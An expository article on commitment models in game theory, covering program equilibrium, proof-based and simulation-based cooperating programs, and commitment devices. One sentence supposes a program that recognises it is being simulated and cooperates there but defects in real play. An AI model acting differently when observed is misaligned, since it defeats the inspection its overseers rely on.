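# What commitment models in game theory assume about enforcement, visibility and the freedom to decline

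## What must be true before a promise can change a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others choose. A game lists the players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoffs for every combination of actions. A player's payoff is a number that measures how much they value the outcome. In much of the theory, players choose separately and cannot bind themselves to anything. Commitment models let a player settle, before play begins, how they will act or what they will pay, and theorists work out which outcomes then become possible.

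The idea of commitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described a family of tactics that all rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Four kinds of formal model now develop this idea: program games, commitment-device games, mediated games and contract models. Players in these models can reach outcomes that unbound players cannot, provided that their commitments meet certain conditions.

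### The example game

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose sensibly both end up worse off than they need to be. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) gives a numerical version, referred to here as the example game. Two people can each contribute one unit of a public good, which both enjoy no matter who contributes. A unit costs its contributor 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second a further 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, that person gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 4. If nobody contributes, both get 0. Contributing counts as cooperating and not contributing as defecting, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

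| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so player 1 doesn't need to guess what player 2 will do. Player 2 reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0, though each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Ordinary trade has the same structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does.

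Suppose the players can talk first, and player 1 promises to cooperate. If player 2 believes the promise, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 2. If player 2 does not believe it, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Player 2 therefore defects either way. Player 1 still has no reason to keep the promise, because talking has not changed the payoffs. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that both players already know everything about the game, so better understanding or communication would not help.

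In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) wrote that "Talk can be cheap when moves are not". For him, a move brings costs or risks, or limits what the player can do afterwards. He deliberately counted enforceable promises as moves, not talk. The payoffs already include everything the players care about. A player who would suffer from breaking their word by more than the 2 they stood to gain is therefore playing a different game, in which the promise does count.

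### Equilibrium, punishment and the folk theorem

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for testing predictions against it: if everybody expected some other pattern of play, at least one player would want to depart from it, so the expectation could not be generally shared. In the example game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Either player gains 2 by switching to defection from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator gains 1 by switching. A player who switches from mutual defection loses 1.

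A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can impose as punishment when the player responds as well as possible. To find it for player 1, suppose player 2 cooperates with probability *q*. Player 1 then expects 4*q* from defecting and 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 from cooperating. Defecting is better by *q* + 1, whatever *q* is, so player 1 defects and expects 4*q*. Player 2 minimizes this by always defecting (*q* = 0), so player 1's minmax payoff is 0. By symmetry, player 2's is also 0.

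An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least the minmax payoff, which is 0 for each player here. It is feasible if some pattern of play, possibly a randomised one, produces it. On a graph, the feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure whose corners are the four payoff pairs in the table. The part of this figure where both players get at least 0 has corners at (0, 0), (3⅓, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3⅓). The payoffs (3⅓, 0) arise when player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates one time in three.

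A *folk theorem* is a result that every feasible, individually rational payoff can be reached in some equilibrium of an extended game. The term comes from the theory of repeated games, where players can punish a defection later. Commitment can support the same kind of result in a game played only once. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved such a theorem for players who submit computer programs, and Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved one for commitment devices in general. Their definitions of "feasible" differ slightly. Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, whereas Kalai and colleagues also allow coordinated randomisation. The difference can matter a good deal in other games, but both definitions give the same region in the example game.

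A folk theorem identifies which outcomes can be stable once the players are able to commit, but not which one they will reach. The region includes (2, 2), mutual defection, and the corner where player 2 does no better than if everyone had defected. Myerson, following Schelling, treats which outcome the players reach as a problem of shared expectations.

### Conditional and unconditional commitments

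Schelling's leading example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "not a cent more" achieves little, since the seller knows the house is worth more than that to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them. The buyer gains by making higher prices worse for themselves, because the seller can now only accept $16,000 or decline the sale.

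The bet is an *unconditional* commitment: it fixes one course of action, whatever happens. If player 1 in the example game makes an irrevocable and visible commitment to cooperate, player 2 can get 4 by defecting or 2 by cooperating, and so defects. Player 1 gets −1, which is worse than if they had done nothing. Giving player 2 the same opportunity does not help, because committing to cooperate is the same as choosing cooperation early, and each player would still rather the other did that.

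Player 1 needs to fix a reaction. Schelling distinguished an ordinary commitment, which settles what a player will do, from a threat, which settles how the player will respond. Suppose player 1 is bound to cooperate if player 2 cooperates and to defect if player 2 defects. Player 2 must then choose between mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 0, and so cooperates.

Player 1 needs to be bound only to the half of the rule that applies when player 2 cooperates, because player 1 would then prefer to take the 4. If player 2 defects, player 1 wants to defect anyway. If a penalty enforces the rule, it must be greater than 2, the gain from cheating. With a smaller penalty, player 1 would still prefer to cheat, and player 2 could foresee it.

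Schelling analyzed a game of the same form and found that the promises needed depend largely on who is tempted to cheat. If only one player is tempted, that player's unconditional promise is enough, because the other can then safely cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted. If they move in turn, the second player must be able to make a promise that depends on the first player's move. If they move simultaneously, both must promise.

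Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish *unilateral* commitments, which a single player can bring into force, from *multilateral* ones, which need the consent of several players, as a legal contract does. In the example game, a multilateral commitment could be a document that obliges both players to cooperate and is void unless both sign. If player 2 signs, player 1 gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing; if player 2 refuses, player 1 gets 0 either way. Neither player can lose by signing. Dafoe and colleagues think that unilateral conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because they bind a player to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. The distinction is not sharp, though. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating American state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have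 promised the same. The states' one-sided conditional promises then work like a joint agreement.

### The common template

The promise "I will cooperate if you do" is a problem when the players move at the same time, because neither can respond to an action the other hasn't taken yet. Suppose player 1 commits to matching player 2's action. If player 2 also commits to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the two commitments. If player 2 instead commits to doing the opposite of player 1, no pair of actions satisfies both.

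Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, address this problem with a rule. Their players choose functions from the other's action to their own. If the two functions fit only one outcome, or fit several and one of those is best for both players, that outcome happens; otherwise both players get the worst payoff in the game. In the example game, two matching strategies lead to mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2. This is an equilibrium because neither player can do better against a matcher: always cooperating also yields 2, always defecting yields 0, and doing the opposite yields −1. But this result depends heavily on the penalty for disagreement. With four or more players, Bastianello and Ismail point out, the penalty would make any combination of actions an equilibrium, since the players can choose strategies that turn any one player's deviation into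 disagreement. Someone would also have to impose the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues avoid circularity more neatly by making each player's commitment respond to the other player's commitment, not to the resulting action. Each player *i* picks a commitment *d*ᵢ from a set *D*ᵢ, and a fixed rule *R* turns the pair (*d*₁, *d*₂) into a pair of actions. Since *R* is defined for every pair of commitments, no circle can arise. Player *i*'s payoff is *u*ᵢ(*R*(*d*₁, *d*₂)), where *u*ᵢ is the payoff function of the *base game*, the game without commitments. The result is an ordinary game in which the players choose commitments, and one can look for its Nash equilibria in the usual way. If *R* may also change the payoffs, all four kinds of model fit this template.

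In a *program game*, each player commits by submitting a computer program that can read the other player's program. A computer runs both programs, and their outputs are the players' actions. In a *commitment-device game*, the commitment can be anything that fixes a player's action as a function of the other player's device, such as a lawyer, an advertisement or a program. Kalai and colleagues also give each player a *neutral device*, which lets the player choose an action of the base game without committing and keeps that action hidden from the other player's device.

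In a *mediated game*, a player commits by letting a *mediator*, a reliable party with a rule known in advance, play on their behalf. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for one who delegates alone, but it has no power over anyone who stays out. In a contract model, the commitment is a public and binding offer of payment that depends on what the players do. The payments are added to the payoffs, and the players still choose their own actions.

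### Four questions to put to any commitment

Schelling imagined a society in which everybody regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. He thought bargaining there would be a matter of strategy and communication. In most of the real world he found no simple, universal way to take on a commitment, and the interesting question was "who can commit, how, and with what assurance of appreciation by the other side". Like the imagined society, each of the four models treats commitments as binding, but under its own rules, which can be identified by asking the same questions about each model.

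A commitment depends on who enforces it. The seller can undermine the house buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. In Schelling's account, enforcement requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due.

A commitment can influence other players only if they know about it before they choose. Unless the seller knows about the bet and understands it, the bet is a pointless loss of flexibility. The actions a promise depends on may also be hard to observe. Someone who buys votes in a secret election cannot check how anyone voted, and may have to pay according to whether the candidate won.

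The effect of commitments depends on who may decline them and what happens to players who do. Schelling noticed that being out of reach can protect people, since a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. In the example game, a player who declines does no worse than without commitments, because the worst the other player can do is defect, which would happen anyway. But in a game whose minmax payoff is below its equilibrium payoff, declining can leave a player worse off than if nobody could commit.

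A commitment can influence the other player only if it reaches them before they are bound. Schelling describes two people bargaining by mail, each bound on signing and unaware of the other's letter until it arrives. Both may sign, which leaves them with incompatible demands and no sale. Player 1's conditional rule can fail in the same way. If player 2 is already bound to defect when they learn of the rule, it can't change their choice, and both players get 0.

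## What does a program game take for granted?

The players of a program game bind themselves without seeing each other's commitments, like Schelling's two people bargaining by mail, but their programs can read one another before choosing any action. Tennenholtz built the model on an idea from John von Neumann's 1945 draft on computer design. A program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs can open and compare with other files.

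### Matching the text

Tennenholtz imagines two programmers who use the same computer, each deciding whether to open some private disk space to public use. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which opening the space counts as cooperating. Each programmer hands in a program in an agreed language, and the computer runs both. The instruction DO(*x*, *y*) means "cooperate with probability *x* and defect with probability *y*". If players could submit only DO(1, 0) or DO(0, 1), they would be back in the base game. Tennenholtz has them both submit this:

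IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1); STOP.

P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two programs. If both players in the example game submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 1 switches to any other program, the texts differ and player 2's program defects, so player 1 gets at most 0. Even switching to DO(1, 0), which cooperates as the original did, leaves player 1 with −1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs are a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

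The promise "I will cooperate if you do" is no longer circular, because each action depends only on a text, which exists before anyone acts. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however. If both players submit DO(0, 1), which always defects, neither can do better by switching, because no program earns more than 0 against it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this program to R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard, who described it separately in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz. They had to use quining, a technique for writing programs that reproduce their own source code, to give the program access to its own text. Tennenholtz's language has a keyword for this.

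### The folk theorem

The same device works for any number of players and any base game. The players first agree on a target strategy for each player, which may include random choices. For each player *i*, they also list the strategies the others can use to hold *i* down to the minmax payoff. They put all of this into a single program text, which every player submits.

The program compares each of the other players' texts with its own, in order of player number. If player *i*'s text differs, it plays its player's part in punishing *i* and stops. If every text matches, it plays its player's part in the target. The program checks which player it is running for, so identical texts can produce different actions. A player who deviates alone gets at most their minmax payoff, and an individually rational target gives them at least that much, so no one gains by deviating. If two players deviate together,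 the program punishes only the one with the lower number. The proof still holds, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.

It follows that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones, which is Tennenholtz's folk theorem. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs of the example game, the 60% cooperator expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 and the full cooperator 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The full cooperator accepts this because any other program would bring punishment and a payoff of at most 0.

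This equilibrium depends on an honest random draw. If the player who cooperates with 60% probability could make the draw in private, they would report "defect" every time and collect 4. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer makes a separate draw for each player when it reaches the DO instruction. Tennenholtz notes in a footnote that with *k* binary digits, the computer can match a probability only to within 2⁻ᵏ. Sixty percent has no exact binary form, and the nearest value with ten digits is 614/1024, or about 0.5996.

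### What the players must share

The proof requires a programming language with only variables, IF statements, a way to compare two texts, and DO. Both players must use the same language, since two programs in different languages never match. The language has no loops, so every program finishes. For richer languages, Tennenholtz adds a requirement that each program reach a DO instruction whatever the other players submit. This is hard to check because there is no general method for determining whether an arbitrary program will halt.

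Later work handles programs that never halt in different ways. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, treats such a program as if it had chosen a default action, such as defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when a program doesn't halt, and restrict the programs so that no player can stall on purpose. The organisers of a tournament of short JavaScript programs, which Filan entered, disqualified any entry that ran too long. A time limit or a default action makes the model easier to apply, but somebody has to impose it, and both players have to accept it as a rule of the game.

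Another footnote covers faulty programs. If a player's program has a syntax error or does not always settle on an action, that player gets a payoff worse than any in the base game, and everybody else gets one better than any in the base game. In the example game, that means less than −1 for the player with the faulty program and more than 4 for the other. Tennenholtz introduces the rule to keep faulty programs from affecting the results. No combination of cooperating and defecting produces such payoffs, so in practice some outside party would have to fine one player and reward the other, which would be a second enforcement system alongside the computer.

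Each program can also read all of the other's text. A single computer receives and runs both files, so the text that player 2's program reads is certain to be the text that decides player 1's action. If the players ran their programs on their own machines and sent each other copies, player 1 could send the matching program and run DO(0, 1) instead. Barasz and colleagues regard the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" as the most artificial feature of the setting. Later models in which players only partly see each other's programs give different results.

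Players must also be willing to let others read their code. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide its donations as a natural case. He tells Filan that trading firms are much less promising, because their programs compete in something close to a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a firm that shows its code gives its competitors an advantage.

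### Who acts on the output

The computer in a program game runs the programs that determine which actions the players are to take, but it need not be the authority that carries those actions out. Tennenholtz remarks at the end of the formal set-up that "the computer is only the tool to run the players' programs".

The difference is hard to see in the disk-space story, because the machine that runs the programs can also open the disks. It is clear in the public-good version of the example game. Suppose both players submit the matching program and the computer prints "cooperate" for each. Each player is then supposed to hand over a unit that costs them 5. A player who keeps it gets 4 instead of 2, and the other player's program can't respond, because it has already run and the players act at the same time. If neither player has to obey the printout, both face the original Prisoner's Dilemma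 again.

The text comparison therefore protects a player against an opponent who submits a different program, but not against one who submits the right program and ignores what it prints. This gap doesn't affect the equilibrium proof because the model defines a player's payoff from a set of programs as the payoff of the actions those programs choose. That definition assumes the actions are carried out, and Tennenholtz leaves open who guarantees this.

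### Nobody can stay out

Every player in a program game must submit a program. The closest a player can come to declining is to submit a constant program such as DO(0, 1), which ignores the other program's text and plays one fixed strategy of the base game. An uncommitted player could play the same strategy, but the opponent's program can read the constant program and react to it, which it could not do with an action chosen in private.

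Like any other way of declining, submitting a constant program does not lower a player's payoff in the example game, but in games with harsher punishments it can trigger them. The opponent can read a program but cannot see the result of its random draws. Suppose one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A program that plays heads with probability one half reveals its odds, but this doesn't help the opponent, because the computer tosses the coin only after the programs have read each other. A neutral device would hide the odds as well.

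### Why exact matching is too strict

An equilibrium based on identical texts breaks very easily. Oesterheld mentions an extra space, or a player who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, else defect". Changing a comment, a note to human readers that has no effect on what a program does, is also enough, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). In each case, both players meant their programs to cooperate, but the programs defect. If half of a population used one version and half another, and they met at random, a player of the example game would get 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The players need to agree on the exact text beforehand, and the folk theorem does not explain how they would.

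Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. In the tournament that Filan entered, many programs looked for a particular string in the other program and cooperated if they found it. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, around 2014, and thinks the winner contained the words that other programs were looking for but defected anyway. A sound test has to examine what the other program does, and researchers have developed two ways to do that.

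### Proof in place of matching

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers.

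If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent in the example game can therefore get at most 2, by cooperating in a way that FairBot can prove. It is less obvious what happens when FairBot plays against a copy of itself. Each seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that around 95% expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

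In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second one does. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so *B* is true. In the same way, if *B* is provable, then *A* is true. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. The system can prove this last implication from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*". Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

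The argument does not require the two texts to be the same. The players may use different programming languages and even different proof systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that the two systems share a core that is strong enough for Löb's theorem and can prove that both systems include it. The players therefore still need some agreement, though much less than agreement on a text.

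Programs that look for proofs about each other also need to search long enough proofs. FairBot as described is not really a program, because no procedure can decide in general whether a proof exists. Critch and colleagues study versions that try every proof of up to *k* characters. Take a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and match it against one that always defects. With *k* = 10 it cooperates and is exploited, since no proof fits into ten characters. With *k* = 1,000,000,000 it finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of the bounded FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperate once *k* is large enough. The theorem does not specify how large. If the players of the example game set *k* too low, each gets 0 instead of 2. Trying proofs in alphabetical order also takes time that grows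 exponentially with their length. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed making two such programs cooperate on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they expected a better search to make it possible.

Two copies of the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection will defect against each other for large *k*, even though this rule seems friendlier than FairBot's. The reasoning is the same as for FairBot with the two actions swapped. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Programs that can read each other's code can therefore defect as reliably as they cooperate, depending on which action they search for a proof of.

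Unlike exact matching, FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 where defection would earn 4. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot requires a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Proving that a proof-searching opponent will defect means proving that it will find no proof of cooperation, and Peano Arithmetic cannot do this without the extra assumption that it is free of contradiction. PrudentBot therefore searches for the second proof in a stronger system. Critch and colleagues left open whether a version with limited proof length exists.

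Proof search also requires that the opponent's code be intelligible, while exact matching requires only that it be available. DUPOC therefore defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyze, even if that program would cooperate. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

Critch and colleagues suggest a version for human institutions. Two organisations inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. If each has internal rules that make it cooperate once it knows the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues stress that the statement is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement. The arrangement still depends on guaranteed execution, but the guarantee comes from each institution's internal rules, which outsiders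 can check only by inspection.

### Simulation in place of proof

The other approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. A program that always runs its opponent's program against its own and copies the resulting action never finishes when it plays a copy of itself, because each run starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's action. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

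When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on until one of them cooperates without running a simulation. The chance that the chain continues past *n* levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. On average the chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty.

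The value of ε must not be too large, because a player can exploit the unconditional cooperation. Suppose player 2 submits a program that cooperates with probability *q*. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and in the example game player 2 expects

4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

Always defecting (*q* = 0) yields 4ε, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below ½. Ruling out occasional defection requires a smaller ε. The expression is highest at *q* = 1 only if its slope there, 1 − 3ε, is not negative, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most ⅓. At ε = 0.4, a player who cooperates five times in six would expect slightly more than 2.

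The method needs neither proofs nor readable code, so it also works against a neural network. But it assumes that a player has the right and the means to run the opponent's program, and that the program behaves the same way in simulation as in real play. A program that could recognise a simulation would cooperate there and defect in real play.

Programs that simulate their opponent can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, with a variant that tries to prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and, given a suitable ε, with a slightly modified PrudentBot. Players therefore don't have to agree on which of these programs to use. The exact-match program is the exception, because it and the others defect against each other. However, none of the simulating or proof-searching programs is enough to prove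 Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the simulations multiply whenever ε is below ½. Cooper and colleagues control this growth by having each program use a sequence of random numbers to set the depth of its simulations. The program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on shortened versions of the sequence, so each simulation is shallower than the one that started it. The result resembles a repeated game, in which programs can check earlier rounds and punish whoever defected. The method still has an infinite expected running time for small ε because it repeats the same simulations, but storing their results makes the expected time finite.

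Cooper and colleagues show that if all programs read the same random sequence, any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minmax payoff are possible in equilibrium, which is a folk theorem. They show that this result fails without a shared sequence, using an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off gets 14, but only two can do so, and pirate 1 is first in line. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 regardless of what the third does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

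Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability ¾. The program bases its choice on a random number so far along its sequence that all the simulations within one opponent's run contain the same number. Each of the other two pirates therefore sees either steady defection or steady cooperation, and each sees defection with probability ¾, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 averages 13, so its expected payoff is 10¾. If the others punish by defecting instead, its expected payoff is 10 21/32. Both are better than the 10 it gets when all three cooperate, so three cooperating pirates are not in equilibrium.

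A shared random sequence lets the two punishers react together. It also lets the simulating programs detect and punish any opponent that uses private random numbers. But the programs then need a source of randomness they can all read, and each must be able to run the others on random numbers it chooses, which is much more than permission to read their code.

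## What does a commitment-device game mean by "voluntary"?

A program game gives players no way to decline to commit. Kalai and colleagues add that option. They also let almost anything serve as a commitment, such as a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement, so their definition must cover all of these and still produce a definite outcome.

### Two shops that undercut each other

Suppose two shops sell the same item, and each advertises it at $500 with a promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would then have to be $50 lower than the other, which is impossible. If the shops cut prices in turn to keep their promises, they would never finish. The same kind of contradiction arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite.

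Nigel Howard, probably the first person to study such strategies systematically, avoided circularity in 1971 by arranging them in levels, with each rule referring only to the level below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes these "metagames". At the lowest level, both players choose to cooperate or defect. One level up, player 2 chooses a rule for reacting to player 1's action: always cooperate, always defect, imitate it, or do the opposite. At the next level, player 1 chooses how to react to each of those four rules.

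Mutual cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at this third level. Player 2 imitates, and player 1 cooperates with an imitator but defects against the other three rules. In the example game, player 2 gets 2 by imitating, 0 by always defecting, and −1 from either of the other two rules, because both cooperate when player 1 defects. Player 1 gets 2 by cooperating with the imitator and 0 by defecting. But the players still need to agree on a level and on who will imitate. The encyclopedia entry also raises the question of why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention when ignoring it pays better.

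Howard's hierarchy found few applications, and Kalai and colleagues replace it with a single rule, *R*, which turns any pair of devices into a pair of actions. Each device has a response function, which gives its action against every device the opponent might choose, and *R* combines both players' response functions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same work, compares this with John Harsanyi's treatment of beliefs. Harsanyi gave each player a "type" that stands for the endless list of what that player believes about the other's beliefs, and so on.

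For the shops, an advertisement could consist of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to go $50 below the other's posted price, both sell at $450. The rules don't apply to the $450, because it isn't a posted price. Similarly, a device called "match" must specify a response to every device the other player might choose, including another "match". Someone has to enforce this format, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper or some legal authority would reject advertisements that don't determine a price.

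Commitments that work well for the players need not be good for anyone else. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier results showing that when sellers promise to match each other's prices, charging the monopoly price can become each seller's best choice, whatever the others do. A seller who cuts its price wins no customers from the others, because their prices fall too.

### Playing without a device

Kalai and colleagues call a device space *voluntary* if each player can still play the base game without committing. Each player must have a neutral device for every action of the base game, and these devices must meet two conditions. *Unconditioned play* means that a neutral device always chooses its action, whichever device the opponent has. *Private play* means that each of the opponent's devices responds in the same way to all of the player's neutral devices. For example, let *c*\* and *a*\* be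 the neutral devices for cooperating and defecting, and let *r*(*x*) be the action with which an opponent's device responds to a device *x*. Private play then requires that *r*(*c*\*) = *r*(*a*\*).

The constant programs of a program game meet only the first condition, because an opponent's program can read them and respond to each differently. Privacy matters most in games where a player wants to be unpredictable, such as the coin-matching game. If player 2 wins when the coins differ, a device that could distinguish player 1's neutral "heads" from a neutral "tails" would let player 2 win every time. Under private play, the device must respond to both in the same way, so player 1 can choose a side at random and win half the time.

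Under the definition, a device can distinguish a neutral player from a committed one, but not one neutral choice from another. It may therefore treat everyone who stays out worse than those who commit, and much worse in games with harsher punishments than the example game.

### Flexible and tough lawyers

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the definition with a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may hire a lawyer or appear in person. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Lawyers know each other's types. If being aggressive counts as defecting, the payoffs of the example game give this table:

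| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | In person, cooperates | In person, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Tough lawyer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| In person, cooperates | −1, 4 | −1, 4 | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| In person, defects | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 2. This is an equilibrium, because a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer or to defecting in person gets 0, and one who switches to cooperating in person gets −1. A flexible lawyer is also a safe choice, since no other row gives player 1 a higher payoff in any column. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if each spouse either hires a tough lawyer or defects in person, neither can gain by switching.

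A spouse who cooperates in person against a flexible lawyer gets −1, even though the lawyer cooperates with its own type. Because play is private, the lawyer cannot see what an unrepresented spouse does, so it cannot cooperate only with those who cooperate. If it cooperated with them, it would also have to cooperate with unrepresented defectors, who would then get 4.

The table leaves out lawyers' fees, which the 2007 draft assumes to be negligible. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers remains an equilibrium as long as each lawyer costs no more than 2, the gain from cooperating. But any fee makes hiring one risky, because a spouse whose opponent defects in person pays the fee and gets nothing for it.

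### When no single outcome is good for both

In the example game, both players can do well by aiming for one cell of the table. That is impossible in the "game with fighting options" that Kalai and colleagues construct, where each player either fights for a prize, in one of two styles, or gives it up.

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend setter: style A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
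| Trend setter: style B | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A player who flips a fair coin to choose a fighting style holds the opponent to 2, each player's minmax payoff. No cell gives both players at least 2. They can get 5 each on average if a fair lottery picks exactly one of them to relinquish. In a repeated game they could take turns, but here they play only once.

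A trustworthy public coin would not be enough by itself. If the coin picks the copier to relinquish, the copier gets 0 by obeying and 2 on average by fighting, so the copier fights. Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which a neutral party privately recommends an action to each player, fails for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues show this in a simpler version with only one way to fight, where the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 2. A player who disobeys a recommendation cannot change what the other will do, whereas a player who changes devices can, because the other's device responds to the change.

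Results on delegation, in which players hand their decisions to agents, do not help either. Kalai and colleagues describe one by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991). It covers every combination of definite actions that both players prefer to some equilibrium in definite actions. In the example game, this includes mutual cooperation. The game with fighting options has no equilibrium in definite actions, so the result does not apply to it.

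### The proof

Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two-player games with finitely many actions. For each game, they construct a single voluntary device space with equilibria that yield every individually rational payoff pair the players could reach by coordinated randomisation.

A device in this space consists of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. The joint plan *x* assigns a probability to each combination of actions. The players put the combinations in an agreed order and divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as its combination's probability. Any number between 0 and 1 then picks out the combination whose segment it falls in. A player who wants to stay neutral leaves the plan blank, and the fall-back action is then the action that player chooses.

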